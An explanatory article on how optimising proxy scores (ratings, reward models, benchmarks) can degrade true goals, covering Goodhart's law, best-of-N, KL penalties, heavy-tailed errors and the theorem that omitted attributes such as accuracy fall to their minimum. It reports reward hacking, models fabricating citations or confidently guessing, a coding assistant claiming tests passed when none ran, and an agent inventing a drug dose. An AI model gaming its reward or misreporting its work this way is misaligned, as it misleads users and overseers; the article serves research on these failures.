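# Over-optimisation of proxy utility functions in AI systems and the misinformation it can produce

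## Proxies, goals and what it means to over-optimise

Developers often build an AI system by choosing a number and adjusting the system until the number rises. The number may be a count of clicks, an average user rating or a test score. It stands in for something the developers want but cannot measure directly, such as readers who come away well informed. Up to a point, raising the number also brings more of what they want. Over-optimisation begins when the number keeps rising but the intended result gets worse.

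In a question-answering service, for example, members of the public send questions to an AI system and rate each answer from one to five. They cannot check the facts, because they asked about things they did not know. *True utility* is how good an outcome is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it depends mostly on whether the answer is right. The average rating is the *proxy utility function*, or proxy, which is the measurable quantity that the developers make the system maximise in place of true utility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the same terms.

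Suppose the developers now tune the system for higher ratings. Readers mark down answers that ramble or miss the question, so the first rounds of tuning remove those faults and the answers improve. Once the easy faults are gone, an answer can still earn a higher rating by sounding more certain, agreeing with the question's assumptions, or perhaps giving a precise figure where the evidence supports only a rough one. Each of these changes can make an answer less accurate without the reader noticing, so ratings keep rising while accuracy falls.

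*Optimisation pressure* is how hard developers push a system towards a high proxy score, for instance by training it for more steps or generating more candidate answers to choose from. *Over-optimisation* is optimising a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. The usual baseline is the *base policy*, the model's behaviour before developers optimised it for the proxy (in this field, a "policy" is any rule that turns an input into an output).

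### Where proxies come from

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) says that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a road full of human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive the way people do, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. Optimising for average speed changes how the cars drive, and the correlation may then no longer hold.

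Platforms that rank videos, articles or posts use measures of user behaviour, such as clicks and watch time, as proxies. Platforms can record this behaviour without asking users for feedback, and it brings in advertising revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from a misaligned objective, because engagement metrics leave out values such as truthfulness and time well spent.

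Chatbot developers rely heavily on ratings, in which people compare two answers and say which they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and use its score as the proxy. In a cheaper variant, surveyed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), another AI model judges the answers, and the proxy also misses the problems that model fails to notice.

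For mathematics and code, developers can reward a model when a checker accepts its final answer or its program passes a set of tests. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that companies use to compare models, also work as proxies. A company that keeps adjusting its model until the benchmark result looks good is optimising for the benchmark, even if no training run uses the score as a reward. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists several ways such a score loses its meaning: test items leak into the training data, developers report results selectively, or they tune the model to its raters' tastes.

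### Goodhart's law

The general observation comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending in 1971. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

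Goodhart turned this into what he later called, in *Whither Now?* (1997), a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He claimed that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper as the first to refer to Goodhart's law.

The best-known wording came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) and drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin.

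Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's. Goodhart explained the British breakdown largely by the 1971 reform, which changed how banks behaved and led them to compete for deposits with much more attractive interest rates. In machine learning, a measure can fail even if everyone involved behaves exactly as before, because a search for the highest-scoring output will tend to turn up outputs that the score overrates. Strathern's wording fits both cases but doesn't specify how much worse a measure becomes or how soon. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compared versions of the law across several disciplines and noted that the failure is often only partial. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) sorted the law into four variants by mechanism.

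### RLHF, best-of-N and KL divergence

Developers push language models towards a high reward-model score in two main ways. One is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model of people, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions.
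2. They collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them.
3. They have the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The standard reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

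$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73 per cent chance of winning. Training fits the scores only to the recorded choices. If the raters could not tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, their choice between them gives no information about which was correct.

The other method, *best-of-N*, leaves the language model unchanged. The developer generates N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger N means more optimisation pressure.

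Both methods move the system's output away from the base policy, and *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far. For a question $x$, a base policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we work out how many times more likely each answer $y$ has become under the optimised policy, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that policy gives. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. RLHF usually includes KL divergence as a penalty, so training maximises the reward-model score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

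For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, the formula used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10. This slow growth can mislead if it is read as a measure of risk. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A model can change a lot in ways that have no effect on the score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

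Because fresh human judgements are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model to stand in for true utility. It called this model's more trusted score the *gold reward* and trained the proxies on the model's choices. The experiments showed gold reward rising and then falling as optimisation pressure on the proxies grew.

### A worked example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example small enough to check by hand, in which a model can give three answers to a question. Each answer has a true acceptability and a spurious score for features unrelated to quality. The proxy is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score. In the question-answering service, the rare third answer might be a polished fabrication.

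| Answer | Chance under the base policy | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Passable | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks excellent on the base policy's output, where its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88. The correlation is high because nearly all the answers are good or passable, and the proxy scores good answers above passable ones. But it gives the highest score to the worst of the three types of answer.

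Running best-of-N on these numbers shows the effect of optimisation pressure. A single draw has an average acceptability of 0.743. The average peaks at 0.844 with four candidates, which nearly always include a good answer and rarely include the bad one. At 19 candidates it is 0.741, slightly below the single-draw average, and at 100 it is 0.466, because by then the bad answer has usually appeared at least once and the system picks it whenever it appears, since it has the highest proxy score. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 0.552 to 0.637, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

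### Reward hacking and mere imprecision

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy score in a way that defeats the purpose of the proxy. In one case, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course.

Many proxies are inaccurate but still safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, it ignores the kitchen, but switching to a cleaning plan with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. The paper calls a proxy hackable when some change in behaviour raises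 the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their test is strict because a proxy fails it if a reversal is possible, however unlikely a system is to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking by the effect of optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which rules out measures unrelated to the goal, and optimising it must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. A system that ends up mediocre but better than it was does not qualify. In the three-answer example, over-optimisation starts once N passes four, whereas reward hacking in this narrower sense starts at 19.

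### Three kinds of false output

*Misinformation* means false or misleading claims that reach people, with or without intent to deceive. Optimising a proxy can add to misinformation in quite different ways, and we can learn little about a chatbot from evidence about a news feed.

On a ranked feed, people write the false posts and the ranking model determines how many others see them. To measure the damage, a researcher has to know what users saw and what they would have seen under a different ranking.

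A language model can also write falsehoods itself, such as a wrong answer about a medicine or a campaign message built on an invented statistic. In these cases, the researcher checks the text against the facts.

A model may also make unfounded claims about its own work or knowledge. A coding assistant may report that every test passed when it ran none, or a chatbot may state a guess as certain. Checking such claims requires a record of what the model did, or a measure of how often it is right when it sounds certain. A model may make these claims even when its answer is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final result encourages models to guess and to fabricate the reasoning they display.

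A *fabrication* is a claim that a system presents as fact or evidence when nothing available to it supports the claim. It can be both kinds of model-written falsehood at once. For example, an invented court case in a legal answer misleads the reader about the law and misreports what the model found.

### Why truth is easily lost

Some goals are much harder to measure than others. For a content platform, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe advertising revenue as straightforward to measure, the quality of engagement as costly, and the well-being of the community as extremely difficult. Truth is usually hard to measure too, because checking an answer requires finding a source, understanding it and often knowing the field. A reader can rate the same answer in a second, and a short program can count outward signs of truth, such as citations or technical terms, even more easily.

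In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy made of such signs. Citations and legal phrasing, almost absent at the start, became common. Over roughly 15,000 scored answers, the smoothed proxy climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Because the true reward did not fall, this is a stall by the strict definition, not over-optimisation. The researchers chose the surface features deliberately, so the result shows that answers can gain the look of legal reasoning without improving in substance, but not how often this happens.

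AI systems are more likely to produce true outputs when those outputs are easy to check. A confident tone does not help a program pass its tests, for example. But a checker catches only the errors it tests for, and Wang and colleagues note that a flawed one might give a valid proof and a wholly fabricated argument the same score.

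## How selecting for a high score selects for error

Suppose a grader scores a hundred equally good answers, and the grader's errors average out to zero. The top-scoring answer is the one the grader overrated most. Real answers also differ in quality, so the winner usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the grader overrated it. How much each factor contributes depends on how large the errors can get and which kinds of answer the grader tends to misjudge.

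### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four variants. The overrated winner is a *regressional* failure, in which selecting for the proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. If a company tests a hundred versions of a chatbot on a short factual quiz and advertises the highest score, it will overstate the winning version's accuracy, because that version was probably lucky with the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

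An *extremal* failure happens when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the proxy relates to the goal differently. In ordinary writing, precise detail often means that the author knows the subject. Developers who push a chatbot towards more and more detail will eventually get invented dates and page numbers, because it hasn't learned enough real ones. The proxy may have tracked the goal very well before that point. In a simple case from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a model predicts past data with very little average error because its mistakes lie where there are few observations. An optimiser that selects the best predicted outcome can end up in that region.

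*Causal* failure comes from acting on the proxy directly. Careful research tends to produce citations, so cited answers are more reliable than uncited ones. If developers train a model to add citations, the research doesn't change, and some of the new references may be fabricated. This can happen even when the number of citations is ordinary.

In an *adversarial* failure, someone with different aims exploits the measure. If a search assistant ranks claims by how many websites carry them, the seller of a useless supplement can claim on fifty websites that it cures arthritis, and the assistant will pass the claim on to its users.

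The variants often occur together. Regressional and extremal failures need nothing more than selection, which makes them the easiest to treat mathematically.

### When the errors are normal

Let $V$ be an answer's true value, $X$ the error in its score and $U$ the proxy:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 3.5. True value and error contribute equally to that score on average, so the winner's true value is about 1.8.

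With 10,000 answers to choose from, the highest-scoring answer scores about 5.4, but its true value is only about 2.7 and the rest is error. A developer who trusted the score would think the answer about twice as good as it is, but would still be right to choose from 10,000 answers rather than 100. There is no over-optimisation in this case, because the true value of the chosen answer keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

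For normal, independent errors in general, the share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors have four times the variance of the true values, only a fifth of the gain in score is a gain in true value. The highest-scoring option of 100 then has a score of 5.6 and a true value of 1.1.

### The optimiser's curse

If a developer expects the highest-scoring of 100 options to be worth its score of 3.5, its actual value will be lower by about 1.8 on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased.

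Economists already knew a version of this effect from auctions, where the winner's curse means that the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the subject in which the winning bids in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. The review also reports that when students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

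The bias gets worse if most of the options are bad and the system accepts any that measure as an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this for systems in which a language model proposes changes to itself. If a harmful change has a true effect of −1 and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the change passes as an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. When it passes, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 on average, so the developers record an average gain of about 0.5 from a change that made the system worse by 1.

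If developers know how large the errors are, they can correct for the curse by discounting high scores. In the normal example, they would halve them. This removes the bias from the reported quality, but it doesn't change which answer is selected.

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's Curse*. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) says that a process that optimises a measure will implicitly maximise the measure's divergence from its target. "Maximise" is too strong for the example with normal distributions, where selection raises true value as much as it raises error. The claim fits better when some options have much larger errors than others, because a wide enough search will tend to find those options.

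### When the errors have heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A standard normal distribution has a light tail. Values above 5 occur about once in 3.5 million draws, and values above 10 essentially never occur. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, $X$ is heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every positive $t$.

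If errors are normally distributed, an answer with a proxy score of 10 is by far most likely to have a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because either one reaching 10 alone is so improbable. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom, rescaled), an error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 answers. That is far more often than a true value of 5 occurs, so nearly all the answers that score 10 will be ordinary answers with very large errors.

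| Answers to choose from | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: true value | Heavy-tailed errors: score | Heavy-tailed errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

When the error in the score has heavy tails, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 quadruples the winner's score but removes most of its true value. With still more candidates, the winner's true value falls towards 0, the average for a randomly chosen answer.

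Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for RLHF. They modify the base policy so that answers with a proxy score above a very high threshold $t$ become slightly more common, appearing with total probability $c/t$. Each of these answers scores at least $t$, so the average proxy score rises by roughly $c$ or more. If the scores are heavy-tailed, such answers were not very rare to begin with, so the KL divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Since $c$ can be any number, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy score that barely differ from the base policy and, if the true values are light-tailed, are no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it means a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation.

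The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that ordinary training would raise both the score and the divergence. The outcome also depends on the optimisation method. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that best-of-N limits the growth of the proxy score for a class of moderately heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also proved the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, true value rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided true value has no upper bound.

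They then measured the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's text. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for unusually high-scoring strings found only small gains, and the strings it found were text that the chat model would almost never write.

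Overall, the scores were consistent with light tails. This evidence is useful but limited, because the measurements cover scores rather than errors, the two models are small by today's standards, and no search can cover more than a small fraction of the possible strings.

### Weak and strong regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of true value and error. They keep only the top fraction of options by proxy score and ask whether score and true value still correlate within that group. In the *weak* regime the correlation falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless. In the *strong* regime it turns negative and further optimisation does harm. Which one applies depends mainly on the tails:

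| True value | Error | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off (weak) |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly; true value keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average (strong) |
| Power law | Thinner power law | The proxy stays excellent |
| Power law | Thicker power law | Correlation turns negative (strong) |

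A power law is a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks like a fixed power of $1/x$. If the errors follow a power law and the true values are bounded, even mild selection can backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more tightly than the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. But the threshold depends heavily on the distribution of true values. In one of their examples, both the errors and the true values follow power laws, and the strong effect appears only when selecting about one option in four million.

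The term "strong" overstates the harm in these cases. When errors are independent of true value, over-optimisation loses all the gains from selection, but it doesn't push the expected result below the unselected average. It therefore isn't reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' narrower sense.

Selecting for a high score does worse than average only if the errors depend on the options' true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which worse options have thicker-tailed errors, and the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit as selection gets stronger. They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the designers' measure and the goal is 0.8. The algorithm that does best on the measure scores 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate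 for the goal scores 56,539 on it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and narrow "strong" to cases in which optimisation drives true value to its minimum, so a return to the average counts only as "weak". They add a "benign" regime, in which the correlation between proxy and true value fades but true value keeps rising, as it does with normally distributed errors.

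### Is the strong regime the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from these results that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly and that the objective never captures everything the developers want, so some discrepancy between proxy and goal is inevitable. Developers can avoid the strong regime only if this discrepancy has a thinner tail than the goal. Human preferences are complicated, and the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. Maier and colleagues therefore call the strong regime a "plausible default". They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the goal and measure the tail.

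It is doubtful that having many dimensions leads to heavy tails. The sum of many small independent errors, none of them dominant, tends to be close to normally distributed, which favours the benign regime. Heavy tails are more likely if errors multiply or reinforce themselves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users might cause this, though they call their discussion somewhat speculative. Many proxies also have a ceiling. A rating of one to five stars can't contain an enormous error, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Their measurements are the most direct evidence on the tails of reward models, and suggest that those tails are light.

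However, light tails do not make a proxy safe. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reward models' errors depend on true value, although they allow that the models in the earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors. In a small example they give, true value is standard normal and the score is exact, except that answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Every error is light-tailed, yet nearly all the answers with very high scores are middling ones with large positive errors, because such errors are much more common than equally large true values, and the expected true value returns to zero.

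Dependence between error and true value isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error, true value keeps rising even if they are correlated. But tail thickness alone isn't enough to rank proxies. In their heavy-tailed example, true value falls faster when the tail is lighter, because of the way the error depends on true value. The three-answer example in the previous section has no tail, and best-of-N still selects the bad answer.

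Two studies from October 2026 looked for this kind of dependence in real reward models, using tasks where a program can check the answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. One plausible reason is that the facts constrain what a correct answer can say, while wrong answers can differ in many ways, some of which happen to get high scores.

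If both sets of scores are normal, this pattern is enough to make best-of-N improve at first and then fail. Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong answers catch up at about

$$n^\star = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

candidates. Here $d$ is the lead that correct answers have in average score, and $s$ is the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores minus that of correct answers' scores. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, so that $s$ is 0.5. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, wrong answers catch up at about 7 candidates. If they score 2 points higher, it takes about 3,000. So a modest improvement in the reward model can postpone the problem a long way without removing it.

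Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers contained a smaller share of correct ones than the whole pool in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. In three of those six, selecting by score reduced accuracy from the second candidate onwards, and the loss reached 8 to 17 percentage points by the 32nd.

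This evidence is hard to reconcile with the strong regime being the default at the amounts of selection that developers commonly use. It is much weaker evidence about heavier optimisation, or about questions whose answers no program can check. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has almost no effect until the number of candidates approaches $1/\delta$. Maier and colleagues are right that if a reward model badly overrates one answer in a million, a test with 32 candidates will almost certainly miss it.

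## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy can do harm even if it has no measurement error. Suppose the developers of the question-answering service could measure exactly how appealing each answer is, and trained the model on that alone. Appeal is part of what makes an answer good, but so is accuracy, which takes effort and space that could go into appeal. A system with limited resources that is strongly optimised for appeal will tend to divert those resources from accuracy.

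### A budget shared by appeal and accuracy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model in which the state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. A cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound, $b_i$. The system may take any route through the possible states, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value.

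The philosopher Sven Neth gives a version small enough to follow by hand. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls the two attributes happiness and beauty, but we can read $x$ as the appeal of the service's answers and $y$ as their accuracy. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra point of appeal or accuracy requires twice the resources of the one before. True utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$.

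If the service starts with 3 points of each, it has used 16 of its 20 units and has a true utility of 6. One possible route from there is to use up the spare budget and then start cutting accuracy:

| Stage | Appeal (the proxy) | Accuracy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After using the spare budget | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| After losing one point of accuracy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| After losing two points | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
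| After losing all three | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Early optimisation brings true utility close to its maximum of 6.64, where appeal and accuracy are both about 3.32. After that, each point of accuracy given up adds less appeal, from 0.42 points for the first to 0.08 for the last. The system gives up even the last point because accuracy has no weight in the proxy.

### Why neglected attributes fall to their minimum

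Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for any number of attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its lower bound. If accuracy were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could use to increase appeal and so raise the proxy, which means it hadn't finished optimising. This is true however much people value accuracy, because the calculation doesn't include how much they value it.

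Neth points out that the proof uses no assumptions about true utility, so it also covers proxies that have no value in themselves. If developers care only about accuracy but train on the number of citations, accuracy is an unmentioned attribute and falls to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated at the start.

The proof assumes that lowering accuracy always lets the system make its answers more appealing. This is plausible for many falsehoods that readers can't detect. Inventing a striking statistic is easier than finding a real one, and leaving out caveats makes an answer shorter and more pleasant to read. The assumption is much less plausible when readers can spot the errors, because an answer they know is wrong isn't appealing. The system then needs accuracy to get a high score, even though the proxy leaves it out.

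The theorem also describes where optimisation ends up if it never stops, not how fast the system gets there, and real training runs do stop. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested what happens to a neglected attribute over a realistic amount of training, using AI agents that carry out tasks with simulated software tools. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, which made helpfulness a good example of a proxy that leaves something out. In one task, a user asked for a patient to get a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's record. An AI judge gave the run 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety.

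Plaut trained four small open models for safety first and then for helpfulness alone. Measured against models trained only for helpfulness, 84 per cent of the safety gains survived the second stage, which Plaut had expected to undo most of them. Across all the training set-ups, however, models that gained helpfulness lost safety in proportion ($R^2 = 0.77$), although the training data included runs that scored well on both. The budget in the mathematical model can't explain this trade-off, because better combinations were available and training failed to find them.

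This is good evidence against using the theorem to predict what ordinary training will do. But it covers only one training method and one set of tasks, and Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

### How large the loss can get

An attribute at its minimum may or may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *$u$-costly* if it is certain to leave true utility at or below some level $u$. They then ask when optimisation can be $u$-costly for every $u$, however terrible. Their answer is a condition on the set of states that are affordable and have a true utility of at least $u$:

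$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, then for any proxy that omits an attribute, optimisation is $u$-costly when the lower bound on any one omitted attribute is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some $u$, this guarantee fails. Roughly, compactness means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either infeasible or has utility below $u$.

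Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

When appeal is 4 and accuracy is 2, accuracy has four times the sensitivity of appeal, so moving budget from accuracy to appeal already lowers utility. The paper shows that compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows. This holds provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the marginal cost of an attribute never becomes negligible.

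The lower bound on accuracy then determines how far true utility falls. In the example, accuracy stops at zero, which might represent answers that tell people nothing true. If answers could also mislead people, with accuracy as low as −1, true utility would end at about 3.3. With a bound of −10, it would end at about −5.7.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

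The compactness condition is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss under the bounds that actually apply. Suppose the service starts with 2 points of appeal and 2 of accuracy. Optimising for appeal leads to the same end point as before, but true utility now rises from 4 to about 4.25. People end up slightly better off than when they started, even though the condition holds, because accuracy can't go below zero. If the system uses its spare budget first, true utility rises to 6 before falling to about 4.25.

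It is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a worst possible value. Neth's example replaces $x + y$ with

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state exactly as before, and optimising for appeal from (3,3) leads to the same bad outcome. But if $u$ is 0, every affordable state is good enough, including states with accuracy of minus a million (the condition ignores the lower bounds), so the set is unbounded and compactness fails. A condition that depends on how we number the outcomes, when the outcomes and their order are the same, can't be what explains the failure.

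Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has some unmentioned attribute above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

Under Minimal Balance, optimising the proxy never leads to the best outcome, because every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. The end point could still be better than the starting point, as it is from (2,2). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) includes a result of similar strength for language models. In that result, the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part, and the model that is best for the training reward is not the best for the true reward.

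If Actual Balance holds, the end point has lower true utility than the start. Neth's example satisfies the condition when the service starts at (3,3), where true utility is 6, because no state with zero accuracy has a true utility above 4.25. The condition fails when the service starts at (2,2), where true utility is 4. Actual Balance depends only on how true utility ranks the states, so it holds in the same cases when the bounded function replaces $x + y$.

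One could object that the Actual Balance condition assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Under the theorem, accuracy will end at its minimum, and the condition is that any state with minimal accuracy is worse than today's. But developers can try to work out whether the condition holds for their service by asking whether it would be worse than it is now if its answers were as appealing as possible and contained no truth. It surely would be for medical or legal questions, but it may well not be for a service that writes bedtime stories.

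Neth also defines two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible true utility and the true utility the proxy delivers, which is 2.4 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the fall in true utility from the starting state, which is 1.75 from (3,3) and −0.25 from (2,2). Finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal proxy loss. A developer could compare the cost of expert fact-checking with the harm from wrong answers in the same way, if they could estimate both.

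### When the proxy and the goal agree

Optimising a proxy can give the best possible result even when the proxy leaves something out. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Each unit of budget adds twice as much utility when spent on $y$ as on $x$, so the best plan is to spend everything on $y$, and optimising the proxy gives the same plan. We could read $y$ as the correctness of a calculation and $x$ as its presentation. The theorem still applies, so presentation falls to its minimum, but here that is the right choice.

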